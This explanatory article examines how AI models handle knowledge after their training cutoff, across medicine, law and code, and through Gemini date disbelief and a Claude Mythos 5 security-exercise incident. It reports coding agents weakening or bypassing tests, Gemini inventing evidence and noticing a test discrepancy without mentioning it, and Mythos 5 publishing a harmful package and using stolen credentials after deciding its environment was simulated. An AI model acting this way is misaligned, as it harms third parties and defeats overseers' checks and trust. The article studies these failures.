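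A bias toward older guidance does not fully explain the models' errors. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline, accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 percent of its previous level. They also asked whether a recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that had learned when the guidance changed would switch its answers at that year. GPT-5 did so in 3.6 percent of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8 percent and three smaller models never. A model may have learned both the old and the new recommendation but not when one replaced the other.

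Search tools did not consistently improve accuracy. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance rose from 79.7 to 85.3 percent with one set of tools and fell to 76.6 percent with another. In one failure, the model had found the right guideline, but a web search had added conflicting material.

### Why old guidance can outweigh new guidance

The stated cutoff does not explain most of these errors. All the models in *Facts Fade Fast* had data reaching into 2023, and most of the verdicts had changed before then, yet average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Guan and colleagues saw accuracy decline gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found models nearly perfect on medical reversals from long before their training but worse on recent ones.

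A likely reason, as with officeholders, is that people have had longer to write about the old answer. OLMo 2's training data is public, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often Cochrane review titles appeared in it. The counts fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones.

A simplified calculation shows how large the imbalance can be. Suppose that people write about a treatment at a constant rate. They recommend it for M months, then recommend against it for the m months before the training data ends. The share of the text that contains the new advice is

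share = m / (M + m).

If the old advice stood for 40 years, the training data ends six months after the change, and people write about the topic at a steady rate, then only 6/486 of the text, or about 1 percent, was written after the change. If the data ends five years after the change, the share is still only 11 percent. If people write twenty times as much per month after the change, the six-month share rises to 120/600, or 20 percent.

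These shares are not predictions of accuracy, because a model's answers don't depend only on how many pages support each view. A clear statement that a treatment has been abandoned can influence a model more than a routine mention of it, and a date in the question can steer the model toward newer text. GPT-5's 71 percent would be hard to explain otherwise. But the calculation shows why a cutoff shortly after a change offers little assurance that a model will give the new advice. Claude Fable 5's training data ends less than three months after the pooled beta-blocker analysis appeared, while decades of textbooks and articles support the older advice.

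### Old law in new answers

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the US Supreme Court required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled that decision in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now interpret such laws themselves. Suppose that later that year a small company asked GPT-4o whether to challenge a fine based on an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. With an October 2023 cutoff and no search, the model would probably have predicted that the court would defer to the agency. The company might then have dropped a case it could have won.

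Newer models have cutoffs after the ruling, which received wide coverage. But they were also trained on forty years of decisions that applied *Chevron*, and courts don't revise old decisions when the law changes. *NitiBench+* (2026), for example, audited 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that half cite law that has since changed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the share is two in three. A model trained on these decisions learns the old provisions from authoritative text that still looks valid.

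In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) argue that this weight of old judgments affects answers about Indian contract law. A 2018 amendment made it much harder for judges to refuse specific performance, an order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. In early 2026 the researchers gave three consumer chatbots 60 anonymized scenarios, ten of them on this change. ChatGPT got 70 percent of the ten right, Perplexity 60 percent and Meta AI 50 percent. The chatbots scored between 80 and 100 percent on two sets of scenarios about older, settled rules.

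The amendment was about eight years old by then, so the cutoff is an unlikely cause. Old judgments may be the cause, but with only ten questions, a single answer moves a score by ten points. Some of the law was also unsettled, because in late 2024 the Indian Supreme Court had recalled its ruling on whether the amendment covers earlier contracts. Perplexity searches the web, so its errors may come from the pages it found.

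The chatbots also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a rating of 9 or 10 in 31.7 percent of all 60 scenarios, compared with 15 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT. John and colleagues acknowledge that asking the chatbots to act as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict may have raised the ratings.

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on changes in German law that came after the models' cutoffs. In one scenario, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025, and the landlord replies that only a signed letter counts. The landlord would have been right before January 1, 2025, but an email has been enough since then. A tenant who got the old rule from a chatbot might move out without contesting the notice. Without access to documents, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did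 far worse on such questions.

Courts often judge past events under the law of the time, so always applying the newest law can lead to wrong answers. In another scenario, a German police officer ordered a blood test of a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one was available. This was unlawful then, but a new rule has allowed it since August of that year. Prior and colleagues found that web search made models more likely to apply the newer law in such cases. The models did substantially better when the software first identified the date of the events and supplied only the provisions in force at that time.

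Models sometimes fail to recognize which cases a new ruling has overruled, even when they are given its text. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that had overruled earlier cases, which tests reading more than memory. GPT-5 named every overruled case in 71 percent of the 236 examples and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73 percent. When the researchers asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 wrongly answered no 55 times.

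### Test results and real harm

All these studies are tests, and none follows a patient or client who acted on an outdated answer. John and colleagues point out that courts have sanctioned lawyers who relied on unverified AI citations, but those citations were typically to made-up cases, which a lawyer can catch by looking them up. An overruled decision is a real case, so the lawyer must also check how later courts treated it.

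John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they check AI citations against legal databases. Students who had encountered invented cases several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. If the students learned this habit from invented cases, they may stop once they find that a case exists, without checking whether it is still good law.

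Harm from outdated advice is also hard to trace. A patient who feels tired on an unnecessary beta-blocker may blame age or the heart attack, and a tenant who never objects to an eviction leaves no court record. The doctor or lawyer who reviews the model's advice may have learned the old rule too.

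## Code written for software that has since changed

Outdated code often fails within seconds, unlike outdated medical or legal advice, which can go unnoticed for years. Programmers build most software on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. A library that a program needs to run is one of its dependencies. Maintainers release a library in numbered versions, and each new version can add functions, remove them or change how they behave. Before removing a function, maintainers usually deprecate it, meaning it still works for now but programmers should switch to a replacement.

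A coding model learns from programs that people wrote for older versions of software, so it may call a function that maintainers have since removed or install a version now known to have a security flaw. Calling a removed function produces an error, but a version with a security flaw usually runs normally, so nothing prompts the model or its user to look for the problem.

### How models come to call outdated functions

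The machine-learning library PyTorch has twice renamed a function that finds the best approximate solution to a set of equations. Its maintainers deprecated `torch.gels` in favor of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, and `torch.lstsq` in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. Programmers often leave the old names in their code, so public code is likely to contain all three. A model trained on it learns which name tends to follow a given piece of code, and that name may be outdated.

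Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often this happens. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and replacements from eight libraries for the programming language Python. They then found 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other, cut each off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. Their measure was

deprecated usage rate = deprecated calls / (deprecated calls + replacement calls).

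Only 9 to 23 percent of completions called either the deprecated function or its replacement. Among those, the models used the deprecated function 25 to 38 percent of the time overall, but the rate depended heavily on the surrounding code. It was 70 to 90 percent where the original programmer had used the deprecated function, and 9 to 18 percent where the programmer had used the replacement. A company with an old program is therefore likely to get more old code from a model, even if the model has also learned the new function.

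A model may know several versions of a library without knowing which features belong to which. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) wrote 328 problems for *GitChameleon 2.0*, up from 116 in the original *GitChameleon* (2024), and each problem named an exact library version. They chose versions that most of the models had probably seen in training, but the leading models of the time still solved only 48 to 51 percent of the problems at the first attempt. In one problem, GPT-4o mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library and used the setting `bw`, which that version had replaced with two others. Medical models had the same difficulty when they knew both an old and a new recommendation but not the year of the change.

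Even when a model's context describes a change made after its cutoff, the model may ignore the change or apply it incorrectly. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models notes about 270 library changes from after their cutoffs. When given only a short description of a change, the models ignored it in a quarter of their answers, and 43 percent of the programs in the remaining answers ran. Full documentation raised that figure to 66 percent. The models struggled most with changes to existing functions, such as new parameters, probably because they had learned to call those functions slightly differently.

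These models were small or old, and newer ones can do much better. Google developers Schmid and McDonald (2026) acknowledge in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* that Google's models don't know about themselves when they are trained, and may not know about later changes to its software kits. Google therefore wrote a package of current instructions for coding agents. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that the package raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success rate on 117 coding tasks from 28.2 to 96.6 percent.

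### Errors that an agent can see

When a Python program calls a function that no longer exists, it stops with an error message that names the missing function. An agent that can run its own code reads this message, looks for the replacement and tries again. The agent doesn't need to know its cutoff or suspect that its knowledge is old.

Misra and colleagues found that such feedback helps considerably. GPT-4.1 mini solved 44 percent of their problems at first and 68 percent after it saw the error from one test. Letting a GPT-4o agent with a Gemini-based search tool run code raised its success rate from 25 to 50 percent. But the models improved more on the test whose result they could see than on the hidden tests, so a repair may fix only the error the agent sees.

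Many outdated calls produce no such error, because a deprecated function keeps working until maintainers remove it. The outdated choice may go unnoticed until then. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), one system solved 80 percent of a set of code migration tasks when deprecated functions counted as correct, and 50 percent when they did not.

A function can also keep its name but start returning something different. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chatbot plugin for choosing coffee shops that used the library lodash. In version 3.10.1, calling `_.sample()` with a count of 3 returned three random items, but version 4.17.21 ignores the count and returns one. The call still ran after the upgrade, but the plugin stored an empty list of coffee shops. Six failed tests exposed the problem. In a program without such tests, a user might be the first to notice.

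In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer agents handle both kinds of change. They took 203 real upgrades that had required code changes, gave agents each project as it was before the upgrade, and checked the results with hidden tests. The best combination of model and agent software, GPT-5.5 with Copilot CLI, completed 49 percent of the upgrades. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 26 to 28 percent, depending on the agent software. Some upgrades involved library versions from 2023, well before these models' cutoffs, so missing knowledge can't explain all the failures.

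The agents relied more on running tests than on reading about what had changed. GPT-5.5 with Copilot CLI ran tests or builds in 169 of the 203 tasks and consulted documentation or release notes in only 18. In 31.5 percent of the 1,262 failed runs, the agent's adapted code ran but behaved incorrectly. After one database engine upgrade, for example, adding one to the largest allowed integer had to produce an error, but a repair could compile without meeting that requirement. In 71 of the failed runs, the agent weakened or bypassed the tests that would have revealed the mistake.

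Production systems face the same risk. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report by Spotify about an automated dependency upgrade that passed the company's safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users. They don't say that an AI agent made the upgrade, but an agent that relied on the same checks would also have missed the fault.

### How often models choose versions with known flaws

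When someone finds a security flaw in a library, the maintainers usually release a corrected version, and public databases record which older versions are affected. Many flaws get a standard identifier called a CVE. The old version doesn't change, and anyone can usually still install it.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number next to each library in the answer. Depending on the model, 37 to 56 percent of the answers included at least one version with a published security flaw. Most of these flaws were rated high or critical in vulnerability databases. Vulnerable versions often cause no visible trouble. Of the 462 GPT-5.4 answers that included one, 263 installed and passed an automatic check of the code.

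The study probably overstates how often models actively choose a flawed version. It covered only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and when a model gave no version, the researchers substituted the newest one available in February 2026. The most frequent vulnerable entry was Django 6.0.1, which came out after the cutoffs of at least nine of the ten models, so most of its appearances must have come from this substitution.

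To see how much the cutoff contributes, Wang, Wu and colleagues compared the date d on which each flaw became public with the model's cutoff c:

Δ = d − c.

A negative Δ means the flaw was public before the training data ended, so the cutoff does not explain the choice. Δ was negative for 81.8 percent of the combinations of flaw and model. The cutoff can account only for the other 18.2 percent, where the flaw became public later.

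The share of flaws that appeared after the model's cutoff was 9 percent for Qwen3.5 (cutoff January 2026) and 28 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro (cutoff January 2025). The database dated from February 2026, so new flaws had about one month to appear after Qwen3.5's cutoff and 13 months after Gemini's. The share is therefore likely to rise while a model remains in use.

The split is approximate because six of the ten cutoffs came from asking the models. The substituted versions may also have inflated the share of later flaws, but an early effective cutoff could explain some of the 81.8 percent.

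Most of the older flaws probably arise because old version numbers are overrepresented in the training data, just as outdated medical advice is. The typical version that a model chose was released 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff. For requests, a library that programs use to communicate with websites, 75 percent of the version labels were 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist.

Flawed choices are much rarer in real projects, where agents can see existing files and people review their work. Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in public projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published flaw 2.46 percent of the time, compared with 1.64 percent for people. Agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they removed,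 while people removed 1,316 more than they introduced. The comparison is rough because agents and people may have worked on different tasks. The study also checked whether flaws were published before each change, not before the model's cutoff, so it can't show how many of them the agents' models could have learned about.

### An honest report about an unsafe version

A flaw in software may become public only after a model's cutoff. When GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, the newest version of the Python library requests was 2.31.0, and it had no published flaws. In May 2024 the maintainers disclosed one and fixed it in version 2.32.0. Programs normally check a server's certificate, which proves the server's identity, before sending it anything. If a program using version 2.31.0 skipped this check on its first connection in a session, later connections to the same server could skip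 it too, even when the code asked for the check.

Suppose that in late 2024 a clinic uses an agent running on GPT-4o, without search, to write a program that sends appointment lists to a partner's server:

1. The agent installs requests 2.31.0, the version it has learned as current.
2. The program skips the certificate check when it first asks whether the server is available. It then turns the check on and sends the lists.
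3. The tests pass, because the genuine server answers.
4. A reviewer at the clinic asks whether any dependency has a known security problem. The agent answers that none does, and the reviewer approves the program.

Someone who can intercept the clinic's network traffic could now pose as the partner's server and read the lists. The agent honestly reported what the model had learned, but its answer was untrue because the flaw had been public for months. The belief that nobody had published a flaw was true at the cutoff but had since become outdated. The belief that the version was safe was false even at the cutoff, because the version had always contained the faulty code. Any resulting leak would be an unforeseen harm, since both the agent and the reviewer expected a secure transfer.

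If the agent had instead called a function that no longer existed, the program would have stopped at the first test, and the agent could have fixed the code before the reviewer saw it. With the unsafe version, everything the agent saw was consistent with its outdated belief.

The cutoff would not explain the same choice by most newer models. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested ten models, and at least nine picked version 2.31.0, although only one of the ten had a cutoff before May 2024.

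### What version lists, documentation and scanners catch

Telling a model to avoid software versions with known flaws does little to stop it from using them. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared giving that instruction with giving the model a list of suitable versions, compiled from release records and a database of flaws. The table shows the percentage of answers that included at least one vulnerable version.

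| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid known flaws | Given a version list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7 | 51.9 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7 | 49.9 | 27.6 |

To follow the instruction, the model has to match version numbers with flaws from memory, which it can't do reliably. The list gives it the result. Some answers were still vulnerable with the list, partly because about 9 percent of the libraries had no version without a known flaw, and partly because the models added libraries that were not on the list. A version list also goes out of date unless someone maintains it.

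Documentation is most useful for changed functions, if the agent reads it. The company Vercel tested agents on new functions in version 16 of its web framework Next.js. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that agents passed every test when a short index of the documentation was always in their context. Agents that had to open the documentation themselves passed at most 79 percent of the tests when explicitly told to open it, and without that instruction they did no better than agents with no documentation. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, the agents ignored the optional documentation in more than half of the cases, much as the chatbots didn't search for news about Maduro.

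Next.js now adds a notice to projects warning agents that the framework's functions may differ from their training data and telling them to read the documentation installed with it. This addresses the problem before the agent writes any code. However, the installed documentation dates from that version's release, so it can't list security flaws found later.

Vulnerability scanners cover that gap. A scanner reads a project's list of dependencies and compares each version with a database of published flaws. In the clinic's case, it would have flagged requests 2.31.0 regardless of what was in the model's training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that scanners act only after the model has written the version into the project, so someone must run one before the program is used. Scanners can also miss private libraries and flaws not yet in the database, Singla and colleagues note, and a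 match doesn't show whether the program ever uses the faulty code.

Fixing the flaws a scanner finds can be difficult. For 95 percent of the vulnerable versions in the Stack Overflow test, every release in the same major series, such as all versions numbered 2.x, had at least one known flaw. The user then has to move to a new major series, where maintainers are more likely to have changed or removed functions. An agent may avoid this trouble by leaving the old version in place. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* reports that newer models recommend no change for roughly one in three components, and that the most cautious models left 800 to 900 critical and high-rated flaws unresolved. Sonatype sells tools for managing dependencies, so it has an interest in this finding, but there is a real risk that a project will look stable because nobody has updated it.

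A clean scan also applies only to the day it is run. If researchers publish a flaw a week after installation, neither a newer model nor the original scan could have detected it, so scans have to continue for as long as the program is in use.

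## Gemini models that took the present for fiction

A model can also reject correct, current evidence. On November 17, 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. Gemini 3 insisted that it was still 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, which reprints a TechCrunch report, Karpathy then showed the model news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini 3 accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy wrote on X that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

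Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. After he turned it on, Gemini 3 found the same news itself, accepted the date and apologized, writing "My internal clock was wrong."

The episode was harmless because everyone knows what year it is. But the "dead giveaways" were made-up details that supported an outdated belief. If the argument had been about a new drug warning, a user might have found such details convincing.

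Earlier Gemini models had the same problem. In the forum thread *Time craziness from the past*, a user reported that on March 29, 2025, Gemini 2.5 gave the date as May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". According to another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the Gemini app gave the right date while the same model got it wrong in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One user replied that the difference came from the app's tools, which include search.

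### Doubts in the written reasoning

Search did not fully solve the problem. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro several questions on February 12, 2026, and read its reasoning as well as its answers. The model had found current news but often did not treat it as real.

| Question | How the written reasoning explained the evidence |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | "Alternate reality or satire", because the pages were from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term |
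| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were fictional future models |
| Did the vice president host a Charlie Kirk Show episode at the White House? | The search results were simulated, to test the model |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | A wrong system clock, a request for predictions or a fictional setting |

On the third question, the context also stated the date, and the model took this as further evidence that it was being tested. It then decided to answer as if the results were true.

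According to jefftk, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, and the main drawback was the time and text it spent on these scenarios. The tests were informal, but they show that a model can answer correctly while treating the present as fiction. This is risky because a model that treats its answer as fiction may invent facts. On the fourth question, Gemini's reasoning included the option of writing a forecast and presenting it as current news.

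Other users describe worse results. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* is a user's account of converting a website with Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Gemini offered to add links supporting statements about a war. None of the links worked, though the Gemini app gave the same user several good ones. In Antigravity, Gemini's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future, but a model's account of its own errors is weak evidence of their cause.

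*Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* (raoul) describes a user who showed a Gemini model a picture of a log with dates in 2026. The model assumed that the dates were a bug, tried to fix them and would not accept the changes the user had asked for. This kind of mistake can have serious consequences when an agent has access to real systems, as when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a date as proof that it was in a simulation.

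### How a model arrives at a year

When the context gives no date, a model has to infer the year from its training data. Gemini 3's data points to 2024, because it ends in January 2025 and contains little about the final months.

The model also learns a misleading rule about dates after its training cutoff. Any training document that described 2026 as the past was fiction, a forecast or a mistake, because 2026 had not yet happened. Treating such a document as fiction was therefore right throughout training and becomes wrong only when the model is in use.

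Each event after the cutoff also looks improbable. Few people in 2024 would have predicted a vice president hosting a talk show from the White House. But some surprising events happen every year, so a model should expect news it could not have predicted.

A model that knew how its maker releases products could make a better guess:

expected date = cutoff + time until release + half the time in use.

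Gemini 3 came out about 10 months after its cutoff. If people use it for a year, the average conversation takes place about 16 months after the cutoff, in late May 2026. For a model with no information about the date, 2026 would therefore have been a better guess than 2024.

Many developers supply the date automatically so that the model doesn't have to guess it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined open models from five makers whose software usually inserts today's date before the user's message. Six models were given test questions whose answers do not depend on the date, and only the inserted date was changed. When it changed from one date to another within 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong. Overall accuracy moved by only about two percentage points, because most of the switches canceled each other out.

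Much less plausible dates sometimes made a model refuse the task. With a date in the year 3846, Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on a set of exam questions. Zahran and colleagues traced the large drops in Meta's Llama models mostly to refusals that the date triggered. The other four models showed no statistically significant loss.

### One year in the grammar, another in the answer

A model can give the right year when asked and still treat that year as the future. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the two separately. For the first measure, they had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past, while "will" treats it as future. The implied current year is the first year y for which

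P(was or were, after "In y there") < P(is, are or will, after "In y there").

Thirteen models that had completed only the first stage of training placed "this year" an average of 10 months from their training cutoff. Eight placed it before the cutoff year, four in the cutoff year and one after it. Adding a month to the phrase reduced the average error to nine months. One model, which was off by five years, accounts for more than half of that error, and the other twelve were off by an average of less than five months.

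The perplexity method from *Dated Data* missed the cutoff by 2.7 years on average. It estimates the effective cutoff, while verb tense shows roughly where the training data ends, so this error does not make it a worse guide to what a model knows.

For the second measure, the researchers asked for the current year in ten ways. After the first stage of training, the OLMo 2 models' answers varied widely with the wording. After fine-tuning, every usable answer was 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added 200 to the years in that data, the model answered 2223. The year a model gives therefore depends heavily on its fine-tuning examples, while its verb tenses come mainly from the first stage of training.

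Two other measures gave no clear year. In one, the phrase named an event instead of a year, such as the 2028 Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, and the models mostly continued in the past tense even for future events. In the other, the researchers asked the models for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the last Olympic host city or Nobel laureate. Models without fine-tuning gave the answer current at their cutoff 4 percent of the time and a real but older answer 81 percent of the time. Fine-tuned models declined to answer more than half of the questions.

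The researchers then put a sentence such as "The current year is 2058" in the system prompt, using each year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model they had trained with such prompts stated the given year 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7 percent of the time. Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, always stated the given year, and its tenses matched it in 53 percent of cases. Editing the weights could change either measure, but no edit changed both.

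Most of these target years are decades from the cutoff, so the percentages probably make a normal update look harder than it is. When the prompt gave 2029, six years after the OLMo 2 cutoff, the small model also shifted its verb tenses to 2029.

The experiment did not include any Gemini model, but the split could explain how Gemini 3 Pro read the date in its context and still called the news from that date fictional. Futurism shows a similar contradiction in one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which gave the current year as "2025 (as of early 2026)".

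### When disbelief is reasonable

Some users supply forged images, satire and invented scenarios, and a model that accepted all of them as real would be easy to manipulate. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt includes a claim that contradicts real-world facts, such as that crabs have never existed. Users would usually want this, but the true statement "it is 2026" also contradicted the training data.

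Gemini has also often been right to suspect a test. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes safety tests in artificial environments, some of which the model recognized. In one, the stated time was 6 a.m. on November 22, 2024, but an email the model had just sent was stamped 8 a.m. In its written reasoning, the model suggested that this was a "simulation artifact", and it carried on without mentioning the discrepancy. During training, it sometimes expressed frustration at contradictory or impossible tasks, once writing "My trust in reality is fading".

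How much evidence should overcome such suspicion depends on whether the sources are independent. If each of n independent sources is r times as likely to report an event when it happened as when it did not, then

odds after the evidence = odds before × rⁿ.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that an event happened, and each report is ten times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't. Six independent reports raise the odds to 100 to 1. If all six come from one user who could have forged them together, they may count as little more than one report, which leaves the odds at about 1 to 1,000.

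This makes Gemini 3's first reaction to Karpathy easier to defend, since all the evidence came from him. The model was still wrong to invent flaws in the images, because it supported a reasonable doubt with false evidence. In jefftk's tests, the model had search results from different publishers, including a US military site, that agreed with one another. Satire or forgery could explain one of these pages but is unlikely to explain all of them.

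A simulation, however, could explain every page, because whoever built it could have written them all. r is then close to 1, and more evidence changes nothing. The model can rely only on how often it faces an invented internet, which is common in testing but should be rare in a public product. A model that mistakes real systems for a test may also damage them, which is worse than the small loss from treating a test as real, so a model that suspects a simulation can still act as if the consequences were real.

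### What Google has changed

The cutoff can't be the whole cause, since other models are also given news from after their cutoffs and don't react so strongly. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* lists date confusion among three traits that fine-tuned Gemini models have and other models do not. The company's researchers measured this confusion with 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026.

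To find out why the model doubted the date, researchers trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash from before fine-tuning on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo project, changing only the sample answers between runs. The model doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers. The doubt largely disappeared with the original Olmo answers or with answers from two Chinese models. A model can therefore learn to doubt the date from an older Gemini model's answers, even if its own training data is newer.

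Most of the effect came from the small share of prompts that mentioned dates. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion, but deleting the examples had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that the model still learns the confusion from related behavior in the remaining examples. Developers would therefore do better to add examples that handle recent dates well than to filter out the bad ones.

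Google also offers developers a workaround in *Prompt design strategies*, which recommends that system prompts for Gemini 3 Flash include the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year" and the January 2025 knowledge cutoff. An earlier version of the sentence said 2025. A developer who copies the current version and never updates it will give the model the wrong year from January 1, 2027, so it is safer to have the software insert the year.

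The same guide has a stronger instruction for the model to rely only on the supplied context and treat anything else as untrue. This should stop a model from dismissing real news, but it also removes the protection against forgeries and any reason to question an outdated document.

Date disbelief continued into 2026. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that passed on this habit in Google DeepMind's experiment, came out on February 19, 2026, still with a January 2025 cutoff. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a March 2026 cutoff, so it should no longer treat most news from 2025 as being in the future, except perhaps in domains where its knowledge stops earlier. The fine-tuning experiment did not include this model. A later cutoff alone would not remove a habit learned from sample answers, and the model would still have the same problem with events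 after March 2026.

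## Claude Mythos 5 and the date it took as proof of a simulation

Gemini's doubts about the date mostly wasted time. In 2026 Anthropic ran a security exercise with another model that had similar doubts, Claude Mythos 5, and wrongly told it that it had no internet access. During the exercise, the model published a harmful software package on the open internet and used a security company's credentials to enter the company's database. It said it thought the internet around it was simulated partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

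Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, attributed the incident mainly to a false belief. On September 9, after further experiments, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that suited its task.

### From the exercise to the real internet

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercise in this case. The prompt described the setting as a simulation without internet access but did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that some machines in the exercise were connected to the internet.

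Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the run and reached the internet at about the 30th. By about action 70 it had decided to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. It expected the fictional company's computers to install the package. The model spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It looked for an email address, then for a phone number to register one, then for money to pay for the number, before it found a free email service that worked.

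PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems exposed its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

### Unfamiliar certificates and a clock that said 2026

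Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real. At action 81 it noted that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then returned to the view that everything was simulated. Anthropic gives two reasons for this.

One was that the model did not recognize the certificate authorities behind its connections, the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites. Mythos 5 misidentified their genuine certificates as fake. Anthropic doesn't name the authorities or say when they started, so it is unclear whether they were newer than the training data. They may instead be old authorities that rarely appear in training text, or the model may have recalled them incorrectly. Unfamiliar certificates are also common on real company networks, where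 security software often inspects traffic and substitutes its own certificate. When researchers later questioned a copy of the model from this point in the run, its answer included that possibility but gave it little weight.

Mythos 5's other reason was that the systems' clocks showed a date in 2026. The date was correct, but Mythos 5 treated it as proof that someone had staged the environment.

The model's knowledge was not very old during the run. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5, so Fable 5's stated cutoff of January 2026 should apply to both, although the card's section on training data gives no date. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not disclose the date of the run, only that the earliest of the incidents it reported in July dated to April. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations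 on July 23. The run therefore happened roughly two to six months after the cutoff, a shorter gap than the one between Gemini 3's cutoff and its release.

If the January cutoff is right, the training data extended into 2026, but it would have contained so little about that year that a model inferring the date from the data would still conclude that it was 2025.

In a later Anthropic test, a Claude model stated this premise explicitly. The simulated scenario was dated August 1, 2026, and the model reasoned, "If this were real internet in reality (2025), the cert dates would be 2025". Anthropic does not say which model this was. The model correctly concluded that the scenario was simulated, but its reasoning assumed the wrong year.

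Probability theory shows how much depends on that year. Let D be the observation that the clock says 2026. Then

odds(simulated, given D) = odds(simulated) × P(D given simulated) / P(D given real).

Suppose a model is almost sure that it is 2025. It might give a real clock a 1 percent chance of showing 2026, and a simulated clock a 20 percent chance, because the simulation's designer can choose any date. Seeing 2026 would then multiply the model's odds of being in a simulation rather than on the real internet by 20. A model that knew its cutoff was January 2026, and allowed for the months before anyone tests or uses it, would expect every real clock to show 2026. The ratio of the two chances could then be at most 1, so the date would not be evidence of a simulation. If some simulations use invented dates, seeing 2026 would count slightly against a simulation.

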